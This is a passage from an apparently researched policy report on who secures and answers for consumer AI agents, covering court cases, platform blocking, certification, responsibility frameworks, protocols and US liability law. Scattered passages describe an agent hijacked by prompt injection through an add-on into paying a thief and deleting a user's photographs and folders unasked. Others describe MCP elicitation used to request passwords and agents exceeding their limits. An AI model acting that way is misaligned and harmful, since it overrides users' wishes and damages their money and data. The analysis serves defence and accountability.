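A host service can protect its users by refusing agents altogether. If BankCo had kept AgentCo's agent out of Ruth's account, the thief would have received nothing. A bank that has to keep accounts secure needs some power to do this. But a shop that sells its own AI assistant could use the same power to keep out a rival and give the same security reasons.

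### Amazon and Perplexity

The leading court case is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued an opinion (Smith, 2026). The case concerns Comet, a web browser that the AI startup Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. When someone asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

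Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before and after the release that the company's AI products could not enter its store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed the Assistant, because Amazon could then have blocked it. Amazon says it blocked the Assistant anyway on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released an update to evade the block within 24 hours (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

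In a letter dated October 31, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not letting customers add products to a delivery already on its way. It sued a few days later. Perplexity replied that login details stayed on the user's device (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025) and that the agent only carried out its user's instructions.

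Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising. Amazon sells prominent positions in its search results, and The Decoder noted that AI shopping tools could threaten that business. Amazon also has competing tools, including Buy For Me, which lets people buy other brands' products in Amazon's app. Amazon would therefore have had a commercial reason to block Comet even if Comet had been perfectly safe, though this doesn't prove that its security concerns were insincere.

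### Who "accesses" the store?

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is a federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. Under the part of the federal law at issue, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems until the case was decided, and to destroy the data they had collected. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the agents needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's. Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit case about a service that displayed people's contacts from several social networks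 in one place. The court held the company liable because it kept causing messages to be sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed. The Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On appeal, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout. Safari's user is still the one who visits Amazon, and Perplexity argued that the Assistant likewise has no intent apart from its user's. Amazon answered that the Assistant does far more than display pages, and that its actions are Perplexity's because it works autonomously under directions from Perplexity's servers.

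The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity on August 4 and cancelled the order. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person or company, and the court treated the Assistant as a tool. The court took "access" to mean entering a computer. Only the browser on the user's machine communicated with Amazon's servers, so the user had entered them with the tool's help. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not alone count as entry by Perplexity. The court also noted that courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's interpretation could make criminals of ordinary people who used Comet to shop.

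*Power Ventures* didn't change the result, because the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents. He wrote in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) that the appeals court seemed to agree.

The ruling may not help every agent. Muse and dots run on cloud computers that Meta and OpenAI control, so the company's computer, rather than the user's, may connect to the shop. The court left open whether a company with more control over its agent could be the one accessing the shop's computers. This distinction makes some sense under a law against breaking into computers, but it is a poor guide to safety, because an agent on a separate cloud machine may be safer for the user than one in a browser that holds all their logins.

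Amazon's security evidence also failed to persuade the court. Perplexity argued that Amazon's expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks he described, and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon. General research on prompt injection shows that agents can be hijacked, but a company asking a court to ban a particular agent needs evidence about that agent.

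Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

### From hacking law to contract

In a footnote to its August opinion, the Ninth Circuit said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The appeals court had ruled only on the temporary order and the evidence it had seen, so the main case continues in the district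 court, and new evidence about how Comet works could change the outcome.

Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) lists Amazon's reasons as security, privacy and transparency. According to Constantin, Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised recommendations. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, which addresses part of the complaint about login details but not the one about identification.

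An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an agent maker that builds a business on another company's shop, but it fits Muse less well when a customer with an Amazon account just wants help placing an order. That is more like sending a friend to collect dinner, which restaurants don't usually object to.

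Contract law shifts risk to the customer. Amazon's customers have agreed to its terms, so a customer who sends an agent may be breaking them and could lose the account. Perplexity's winning argument, that the user is the one who enters the store, adds to this risk because it implies that the user also breaks the store's rules. The argument could also help agent makers blame users when something goes wrong. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as a claim for compensation.

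### The phone agent that Chinese apps refused

In China, the dispute was about the Nubia M153, a ZTE phone on which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released its Doubao Phone Assistant in December 2025. Sacks (2026), in *China’s Agentic AI Controversy*, calls the M153 the first smartphone with an agent embedded in its operating system. According to the Chinese news report *AI手机一上线，大厂集体“掀桌子”* (2025), ZTE passed its system-level permissions to ByteDance, so the agent could open several shopping apps in turn, compare prices and order from the cheapest.

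Other companies' apps reacted within days. Users said that WeChat, China's dominant messaging and payment app, warned of an abnormal login environment and logged them out, and that two large banking apps also blocked the agent (Li, Lv and Zheng, *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, 2025). The shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay showed their own prompts. The agent imitated a person's taps on the screen, which set off security controls, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025). A bank's system may be unable to distinguish such an agent from malware that operates a victim's account.

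ByteDance soon backed down. On December 5 it announced limits on what the agent could do in finance, gaming and apps that pay rewards for activity, according to Wallstreetcn's *Doubao seizes the entrance, poked the hornet's nest* (2025). Commercial interests were also at stake. Tencent, which owns WeChat, competes with ByteDance. In SMU's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall*, the computer scientist Pradeep Reddy Varakantham warned that agents threaten apps' advertising revenue by reducing the time people spend in them. He was also surprised that ZTE had granted such powerful permissions without the app makers' consent.

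One answer from the Chinese industry is *double authorisation*, under which an agent may operate an app only if both the user and the app's maker consent. A Beijing court took a similar approach in 2016, in a case between the social networks Weibo and Maimai, when it required consent from both the users and the platform before another company could take the users' data. Chesney ruled similarly in Amazon's case, holding that a customer's permission was not enough without Amazon's.

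Double authorisation has an advantage for services such as WeChat, where one person's account contains messages from many others who never agreed to an agent's access. The app maker can refuse on their behalf. It can also offer the agent a narrow, official connection, so that the agent doesn't have to imitate a user's taps. But the rule also lets any app refuse an agent without giving a reason. An agent that compares prices would need permission from every shop, and the most expensive shop would have the least reason to agree. Varakantham suggests that agents might pay for access or share revenue with apps. That could settle the commercial dispute, though users might face higher prices or biased recommendations as a result.

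### What European law makes phone platforms open

The European Union limits the power of the largest platforms, which its Digital Markets Act of 2022 calls gatekeepers, to block agents. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper that controls an operating system or virtual assistant must give other companies free and effective access to the features its own services use. If Siri can operate other apps on an iPhone, for example, Apple may have to give a rival assistant the same ability. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must share the Android features that its Gemini assistant uses.

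The same article has a security exception that lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to keep this access from compromising the integrity of its system, provided it justifies them. Apple therefore couldn't refuse a rival just because agents are risky, since Siri faces some of the same risks. It could presumably block an agent that it had shown to follow hidden instructions, or require the same permission prompts that Siri needs. The exception protects the integrity of the system and its features and doesn't mention the user's losses, so it may not cover an agent that leaves the phone's software intact but sends the user's money to a thief.

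Article 6(4), which covers apps and app stores from outside the gatekeeper's own store, does let gatekeepers offer justified settings to protect users' security, but not turn them on by default. This stops a gatekeeper from using defaults to favour its own store, but the evidence that people rarely study security choices is a reason to make the safe setting the default.

Apple and Meta have already argued over whether Apple restricts access to its technology to protect users or to hold back competitors. In December 2024 Apple said that Meta had made 15 requests for access to Apple's technology, and that granting them all could let Meta read people's messages and emails. Meta replied that Apple used privacy as an excuse for anticompetitive behaviour. Both arguments apply to Muse, because it needs a lot of personal data to be useful and competes with Siri.

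The access duty has large gaps. It covers the operating systems of iPhones, iPads, Android phones and Windows computers, but not macOS, which the Commission has not designated. Apple's planned limits on Full Disk Access for Mac apps therefore fall outside it, even if they favour Siri. The duty also doesn't require a shop or bank to accept agents. Amazon's marketplace is a gatekeeper service under other parts of the act, so users can have their marketplace data sent to a company they choose. But Zhang and Xu (2026) point out in *Delegation Rights* that a platform can hand over data and still ban agents from operating accounts.

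### A right to send an agent

Zhang and Xu propose to fill that gap with a *delegation right*, which would let account holders authorise an agent to act in their name. They could withdraw that authority at any time. The agent could do only what the user's own account allows, so the right would not permit it to collect data at will or get around a website's security.

The argument is mainly economic. If platforms can refuse any agent, they can exploit companies that have already invested in reaching them. For example, if an agent maker spends $1 million adapting its product to one shop, the shop can then demand most of the profit in return for not blocking the agent. Companies that expect this will invest less, including in safety. But if users can send any agent they like, agent makers will also spend too little on safety, because some of the cost of a mistake falls on the platform or on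 other people.

The paper therefore recommends *certified delegation*. An agent that meets a published standard would gain protected access, and a platform couldn't refuse it just because it is automated. A platform could still refuse an uncertified agent. This arrangement did better in the paper's simulations, but Zhang and Xu chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the results don't show how large the benefit would be in a real market.

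To earn a certificate, an agent maker would have to verify the user's authorisation, collect only the data a task needs, limit the load on the website and keep reliable logs. The agent would have to disclose that it is automated where that matters to the platform's integrity. Certification would be specific to a task, so an agent approved for comparing products couldn't also pay for them. The agent would need further confirmation from the user before making an irreversible transfer or deleting important data.

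Platforms would have to honour credentials that show what the user has delegated. OAuth, a widely used standard, already lets a service issue a token, a digital key that opens only certain functions and that the user can cancel. An agent with a token doesn't need the user's password, so using tokens would remove one of Amazon's complaints about Muse.

A platform that refused or suspended a certified agent would have to record its technical reasons. The agent maker could then fix the problem, appeal and apply for certification again. In an emergency, the platform could suspend the agent first, for a limited time.

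| Party | Would answer for |
|---|---|
| Agent maker | Actions outside the user's authority, unsafe automation, missing logs and misleading claims of compliance |
| Host service or platform vendor | Arbitrary exclusion, favouring its own products under the name of security, and careless basic security |
| User | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, misusing a safe one or overriding required warnings |
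| Certifier | Grossly careless or corrupt reviews, and failure to update standards after learning of a risk |

This is better for users than OpenAI's terms, since Ruth did none of the things listed in her row. The host's row would also cover the gym-booking company if its software really did let one customer cancel another's place.

### Would certification favour large companies?

Zhang and Xu accept that a strict standard could become a barrier to entry and that powerful companies could capture the certifier. A fixed cost is a bigger burden for a small company. If certification cost $200,000 a year, an agent maker with 10,000 users would pay $20 per user, while one with 10 million would pay two cents. They also suggest that makers of high-risk agents might need insurance or a financial bond, which would widen the gap.

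The paper recommends lighter checks for low-risk tasks, which would help a small company that only compares prices. They would help OpenClaw less, because users set it up in so many different ways that a certifier would struggle to say what it had approved. The project could offer a locked-down version for certification, but users would lose some of the freedom that attracts them to it. The present arrangement doesn't favour small companies either. Amazon can block any agent it detects, and a startup has less to offer in negotiations than Meta does.

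Who certifies an agent matters more for competition than the fee. Platforms know their own systems best but have a conflict of interest when they sell a competing agent. Governments don't have that conflict but may update their rules too slowly. Zhang and Xu prefer independent auditors under public oversight when the platform and agent maker compete, as in Amazon's dispute with Meta.

### What a certificate can't tell a bank

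Websites have security needs that no general test for certifying agents can cover. A bank detects fraud partly by looking for unusual behaviour, and agents may behave differently from its usual customers. It also has to respond to attacks that appeared after an agent was last reviewed. A bank could fairly object if it had to admit certified agents and also pay for the fraud they caused, so the rules on access need to be decided together with the rules on who bears payment losses.

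Like app review, certification could miss a danger that an add-on introduces later, so the standard would have to cover add-ons as well as the agent. It would also have to specify what a confirmation prompt must show, since Ruth approved her payment without seeing the account number. Logged refusals would help, though the paper doesn't emphasise this. If BankCo refused an agent after seeing it change account numbers, other banks could learn of the danger from its record.

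The case for making hosts explain why they block an agent is stronger than the case for making them admit every certified agent. A bank with evidence of fraud could easily do this. A shop whose real objection is lost advertising would find it harder, and a regulator could compare how the shop treats rival agents with how it treats its own. Hosts should keep more freedom to refuse on suspicion for payments and private messages, where a mistake can hurt people who never chose the agent. Protected access makes more sense for searching and comparing products, where the risks are smaller and hosts have more temptation to exclude rivals.

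Agents should have to identify themselves under any of these rules, because a website can't apply a security policy to software it mistakes for a person. But Perplexity hid its agent from a shop that had already said it would block the agent. If websites automatically block agents that identify themselves honestly, agent makers will keep disguising their products, and banks and shops will find it harder to tell a customer's agent from a thief's.

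## How do frameworks and standards divide the work?

Before anyone can certify an agent, the companies involved need to agree on who secures which part of it. Several industry groups proposed ways to divide the work in 2026, and most borrowed from cloud computing, in which businesses rent computers and software from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. The cloud approach divides security between two businesses that have a contract, so it is harder to apply when one party is a person at home.

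### Shared responsibility in the cloud

Under the cloud industry's *shared responsibility model*, the provider secures the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps each customer's data separate, while the customer decides what to store and who can open it. *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained* (Pik, 2026) gives an example of a failure on the customer's side, in which Deep Root Analytics exposed 198 million American voter records in Amazon's cloud storage in June 2017. Amazon's systems were working and offered encryption and access controls, but the firm hadn't turned them on.

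The customer's share of the security work depends on what it rents. A customer that rents bare machines must secure almost everything it installs on them. If it rents a platform for building software, the provider also looks after the tools. With a finished application, such as an online email service, the provider runs nearly everything, and the customer mainly chooses the settings and decides who gets an account.

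This arrangement suits businesses reasonably well. A company can compare services before it signs, ask for an independent auditor's report and hire staff who know which settings matter. Its contract can specify who pays if something goes wrong. But none of this prevented Deep Root's mistake, and the voters whose records it exposed had no say in the arrangement.

### One accountable party for each component

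The most detailed adaptation for AI is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose founding members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. CoSAI's governing board approved the framework on May 26.

The framework divides an AI system into five layers: the organisation's use of AI, the information the system handles, the application, the platform that runs it, and the model. It also describes eight roles. Four belong to the companies that train the model, supply data, run the model for others and provide the cloud computers. Two are the *agentic provider*, which supplies the software for planning tasks and running tools, and the *application developer*, which builds the product. The last two are the people who govern an organisation's AI and the people who use it.

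AgentCo would be the application developer in Ruth's case, and also the agentic provider if it wrote the planning software itself. CoSAI uses "platform" to mean cloud services, so PlatformCo's operating system and app store don't clearly fit any of its roles. It also has no separate role for a registry, an add-on author or a bank that an agent acts on.

CoSAI's main rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. It uses "responsible" for the party that does the work and "accountable" for the party that answers for whether it gets done. For plug-ins and data connections, CoSAI makes the application developer accountable and the end user or organisation responsible. AgentCo would therefore have to answer for how its agent handled the add-on that robbed Ruth, even though she chose to install it.

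The rule addresses the risk that two companies may each assume the other is checking something. But CoSAI makes an exception for the most independent agents, where a single accountable party would be most useful, and has the application developer and the agentic provider share accountability.

The framework grades an agent's independence from level 0, where software only supplies information, to level 5, where a person reviews the agent's decisions afterwards. The scale is based on one for self-driving cars. The user is accountable at levels 0 and 1, because a person starts every action. At level 2, a person approves the agent's plan, but the application developer becomes accountable for the agent's behaviour and has to build a proper approval process. At level 3, the agent works within fixed limits while a person watches, and the developer has to enforce those limits.

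Ruth's payment was roughly a level 2 action because she approved it, and the deletion was level 3 or above. CoSAI would hold AgentCo accountable for the agent's behaviour in both cases. OpenAI's terms for dots instead make users responsible for what the agents do.

### A prompt injection at work and at home

CoSAI illustrates the layers with an attacker who uses prompt injection to extract personal data from a database connected to a company's chatbot. Four parties are each accountable for a different safeguard. The table adds the nearest equivalent in Ruth's case.

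| Party in the example | Accountable for | Equivalent in Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documenting known weaknesses | ModelCo |
| Cloud platform provider | Isolation that contains the damage | PlatformCo, in part |
| Application developer | Guardrails, checks on input and limits on data access | AgentCo |
| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot can reach and responding to incidents | Ruth, or nobody |

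The example is useful because it shows that one company's mistake doesn't excuse another's. A model provider still has to address its model's weakness even if the application developer set up the database badly. The aim is to identify which safeguards failed and who has to repair each one. That helps a company recover from an attack, but it doesn't determine how four accountable parties should split the cost.

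The last row is the hardest to apply at home. Ruth chose what her agent could reach, but only from a list of permissions that AgentCo wrote. She has no system for classifying her data and no plan for responding to an attack. Although CoSAI doesn't specify this, the better reading is that AgentCo takes on much of the deploying organisation's work when it sells an agent to the public, because it sets the defaults and is the only party that could prepare for incidents affecting many users.

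### What the framework leaves to users

CoSAI makes individual users responsible for following acceptable-use rules, reporting problems and limiting the data they enter. These duties are modest enough for most consumers to meet. CoSAI also says that users "rely on application developers and providers for AI security controls".

But many of the framework's tables combine "End User/Organization" in a single column, which lists many more duties, including managing access, setting usage policies and finding unapproved AI tools. The end user or organisation is also accountable for user training, so at home Ruth would be accountable for training herself. For emergencies, the framework suggests that an "incident commander" should be able to halt an agent within seconds, and leaves a full shutdown to a senior executive.

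CoSAI wrote these parts for companies, although its examples of managed applications include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which millions of consumers use. Some of the duties could still help consumers if agent makers adopted them. The framework requires that a person be able to intervene immediately in any autonomous agent, and it calls for testing the off switch on the most independent agents every month or after each new deployment. Ruth might have saved some photographs if her agent had shown what it was deleting and offered a stop button.

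The cloud categories also fit agents on home computers badly. In a managed application, CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for the documents the system retrieves and for the text that directs its planning and use of tools. When customers build on rented machines, they are accountable for both. Dots resemble a managed application, while a copy of OpenClaw that someone installs and configures is closer to a system built on rented machines. Ruth's agent is somewhere between the two, because it runs on her laptop but AgentCo wrote the program and only AgentCo can fix it.

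### Where the frameworks disagree

The Frontier Model Forum uses "deployer" for whoever serves an agent to users, so AgentCo would clearly be a deployer. Its brief lists measures deployers can take: sandboxing, minimal access, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs. Model developers can anticipate how people will use their models and work on defences against prompt injection. The brief names tool suppliers as a separate group but assigns them no task.

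The Frontier Model Forum says that users determine what an agent is for and how much it can access, and that the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant. It also wants users to have help understanding the risks and withdrawing permissions, but doesn't specify who should provide it. The Forum's brief mostly describes what each party "can" do, so a company could endorse all of it without promising anything.

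The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, took a stricter approach in June with its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026). The model maps an earlier list of 247 security objectives, divided among five roles in the supply chain, onto ten layers of an agent system. It also introduces an *Agent Owner*, who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions".

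Naming an owner makes sense inside a company, where an agent might otherwise keep running after the employee who set it up has left. At home, the natural owner would be the user. Ruth would then be accountable for her agent following an instruction she couldn't see, with no right to pass that accountability to the company that designed the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance wrote its model for enterprise systems, so it is weak support for treating consumers this way.

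Anthropic sent its own proposal to the US standards agency NIST in April. According to Pik, an accompanying Anthropic paper, *Trustworthy Agents in Practice*, divides an agent into four layers: the model, the *harness* (the instructions and safeguards around the model), the tools, and the environment where the agent runs. Pik concludes that the model provider is responsible for only the first layer and the organisation deploying the agent is responsible for the other three. His company, Backslash, sells products to secure those three, so it benefits if customers accept this reading.

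In the sentence Pik quotes, Anthropic's paper makes the narrower point that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through "a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool, or an exposed environment". This is true whoever configured the harness. Anthropic also builds Claude Code and the Claude apps, so it writes much of the harness for those products itself. A company that supplies both a model and an agent can't make its customers responsible for the harness just because the harness is named as a separate layer.

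| Framework | How it divides an agent system | Who answers for the agent's actions | What a private user could face |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Five layers, eight roles | Mainly the application developer, once the agent goes beyond single steps | Three modest duties, or a company's duties if the user counts as the organisation |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Ten layers, five roles and an Agent Owner | The Agent Owner | Accountability for everything, if the user counts as the owner |
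| Frontier Model Forum | Layers of controls, five groups of parties | Nobody in particular | Choosing suitable tasks and permissions |
| Anthropic's four layers, as Pik reads them | Model, harness, tools, environment | Mainly the deploying organisation | Three layers of four, if the user counts as the deployer |

The frameworks agree that no company can secure an agent alone. They differ most on who is ultimately accountable. Under each one, the result for Ruth can be very different depending on whether she counts as a user, an owner or an organisation.

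### What governments have published

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance that many American companies follow, but it doesn't regulate them. In February 2026 it launched an initiative to support industry-led agent standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

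The same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outlined a possible NIST project on how organisations could identify agents and control their access. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST is still collecting comments, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, lists a draft project description as a future step. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST's recent documents use for AI.)

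NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future*, which deals more directly with consumers, explains that a company can give each of its own agents a separate identity but has little control over the agents its customers use. If people give an agent their passwords, a bank may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST wants agents to have their own credentials, tied to the person they act for. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at ways to do this, but its work is at an early stage. NIST also accepts that the secure method will have to be easy, or people will keep sharing passwords.

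Industry coalitions asked NIST for something similar in comments published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. They pointed out that websites' current bot-detection systems are built to block automation, not to recognise an agent that a customer has authorised. With a reliable way to prove that authorisation, a shop could admit authorised agents without admitting every bot that claims to act for a customer. In October, NIST continued its series on identity with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

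Older security guidance is also of little help when an agent does harm without an attacker. Pik cites an analysis by Ilya Kabanov, who found that all seven example incidents in NIST's guide to incident response begin with an attacker. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA addressed part of this gap in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices cover incidents in which an agent exceeds its limits without instruction from its operator or an attacker. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but note that the practices may also apply to those that deploy them.

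On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft report that classifies attacks on agents and the defences against them, with comments due by December 18. The classification could help companies and courts describe what went wrong in an attack, but it doesn't assign responsibility for the defences to anyone.

Binding federal standards for agents look unlikely soon. When the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the NIST centre that launched the agent initiative had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, although it had co-written the incident practices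 a month earlier.

Singapore has addressed users more directly. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026, and one of its four parts covers end-user responsibility. That part mostly describes what organisations should do for users, such as telling them what an agent can do and whom to contact about problems, and training employees who work with one. This makes sense, because people can't use an agent responsibly without that information. But the framework is for organisations that deploy agents, so it offers less to someone who installs OpenClaw on their own.

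National cyber agencies have also issued joint guidance for organisations. According to Enterprise Security Tech, it recommends giving every agent a distinct identity, strong authentication and only the access it needs. A commentator quoted by the publication would add a human owner who approves what each agent may do. In a company, that owner can be someone with security training, but at home it would be the user the safeguards are supposed to protect.

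### What protocols settle

Protocols are rules for how programs exchange messages, and they give companies a common way to build some of these safeguards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools, and Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other. With Agent2Agent, an agent publishes a description of what it can do and how others should prove who they are, and another agent can then send it a task. Ruth's agent could use this to ask an airline's agent to change a booking.

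These protocols rely largely on older standards such as OAuth to establish who is calling (*identity*) and what they may do (*authorisation*). NIST describes an OAuth extension that ties a token to the program that received it, so a thief who copies the token can't easily use it. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows much more precise permissions. BankCo could use it to issue a token for a single payment of $1,800 to one account.

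Even that token might not have protected Ruth. Her agent had already replaced the plumber's account number with the thief's, so it would have requested a token for the wrong account, and the protocol would have transmitted that request without error. BankCo could have stopped the payment by showing Ruth the account number on its own screen and warning her that it didn't match the plumber's name. A protocol can support this check, but BankCo has to build it. Payment companies are also developing protocols for purchases by agents, which raise separate questions about who bears a loss.

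The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that standards such as MCP let users grant access to a tool for one task only, but that their security depends on how carefully each company implements them. MCP also lets a tool's server ask the user for more information partway through a task, which is called *elicitation*. NIST notes that someone could use elicitation to ask for a password, even though the protocol warns against using it to collect sensitive information.

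Tools can also change after a user approves them. Pik describes a security team that found 14 connected MCP servers. Three had issued updates the previous week that nobody had reviewed, and one offered a function that hadn't existed when the team approved the server. The protocol had connected all of them properly. An agent maker could require fresh approval whenever a tool's functions change.

The Frontier Model Forum observes that older identity standards assume software behaves predictably and acts as one known person or machine. But an agent may hand part of a task to a second agent, which may call a third company's tool. Each token along the way can be valid even though the user never wanted the final action.

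Anthropic has passed control of MCP to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and Google has done the same with Agent2Agent. This reduces the risk that one company will change a protocol to suit its own products. The foundation's projects maintain the specifications, but they don't inspect every tool that uses them or compensate people harmed by a bad tool.

### When voluntary standards start to matter

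Publication alone does not bind AgentCo to any of these frameworks, guides or protocols. CoSAI says its framework sets no consequences for failure and leaves liability to laws, contracts and organisations' own policies. It advises organisations to agree on remedies in their contracts with suppliers. A large business may be able to negotiate these remedies, but Ruth could only accept AgentCo's terms or choose another agent.

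Companies can have legal or commercial reasons to follow a voluntary standard. They may have promised to follow it in a contract, or buyers may refuse to deal with suppliers that don't. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, expects NIST's work on agents to influence procurement requirements and regulatory supervision. Legislators can also reward compliance. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

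Standards can also influence whether a court finds a company negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. American courts generally treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but not as the final answer. In the best-known example, the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats without reliable radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held that the tugs should have had them.

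By the same reasoning, AgentCo could not escape liability just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. This matters when companies write the standards they have to meet, because they have a reason to set them low.

Ruth's lawyer could cite CoSAI's framework as evidence that the industry expects application developers to take responsibility for plug-ins and build a proper approval process. AgentCo could reply that the framework is new, voluntary and meant for organisations. It could also cite the duties that several of these documents give users, and argue that Ruth granted more access than she needed to.

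Her lawyer would also have to show what AgentCo should have done differently, and the frameworks are less helpful for that. CoSAI calls for "input validation", for instance, but AgentCo could claim to have done some. A rule that every payment prompt must show the recipient's account number would be much easier to apply, because a judge could see that AgentCo's prompt didn't show it without understanding how language models work.

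## Who is liable under United States law?

The United States has no federal law on who pays when a consumer AI agent does harm. Victims have to rely on older rules, mostly from state courts and legislatures, so the outcome can vary by state. They can't sue the agent itself because, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz points out, software can't appear in court or pay damages. Courts will therefore look for a person or company behind it.

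A victim can bring several kinds of claim in one lawsuit.

| Type of claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Works best against |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant didn't take reasonable care, and this caused harm that the law compensates | The agent maker |
| Product liability | A defective product caused an injury or damaged other property | A commercial agent maker, and sometimes the model provider |
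| Agency law | The defendant authorised the act, appeared to authorise it or later accepted it | The business or user the agent was acting for |
| Contract | The defendant broke a promise, and this caused a loss | The agent maker |
| State consumer law | A deceptive or unfair practice caused a loss | A company that oversold its product's safety |
| Computer-crime law | The defendant knowingly or intentionally broke into a computer or damaged it | The thief |

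### Negligence

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz thinks negligence may become the main legal theory in lawsuits about agents, because courts can adapt it to new facts. A court could look at how a company tested and monitored its agent and how it responded when something went wrong.

A negligence claim is strongest against the agent maker because the plaintiff can often name a precaution that its program lacked. A claim against the model provider is harder to win because the provider can reply that it trained the model carefully, published the known weaknesses and had no say in what the agent maker connected to the model. A registry might be negligent if it kept listing an add-on after learning that it was harmful, but the registry would probably invoke Section 230, which protected Apple in *Diep*.

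The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios in August that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness while the industry is still working out what careful practice is. Proving carelessness may get easier in a few years, once better methods are common, because a company that lets its agent act with little oversight could then look negligent even if the same conduct could pass as reasonable today.

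Plaintiffs also worry that they can't show what happened inside a model, but Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that they may not need to. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact alone. The same reasoning applies to an agent that deletes a folder nobody asked it to touch. It applies less well to prompt injection. Even a carefully built agent sometimes follows a hostile instruction, so one successful attack doesn't show that the agent's maker was careless.

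The agent maker can also blame the user. In most states a plaintiff's own carelessness reduces the damages, and in a few it defeats the claim. Blaming the attacker is less likely to work, since courts often reject that argument when the defendant should have foreseen the crime. Agent makers would struggle to argue that a prompt injection attack was unforeseeable, because they have published many warnings about such attacks.

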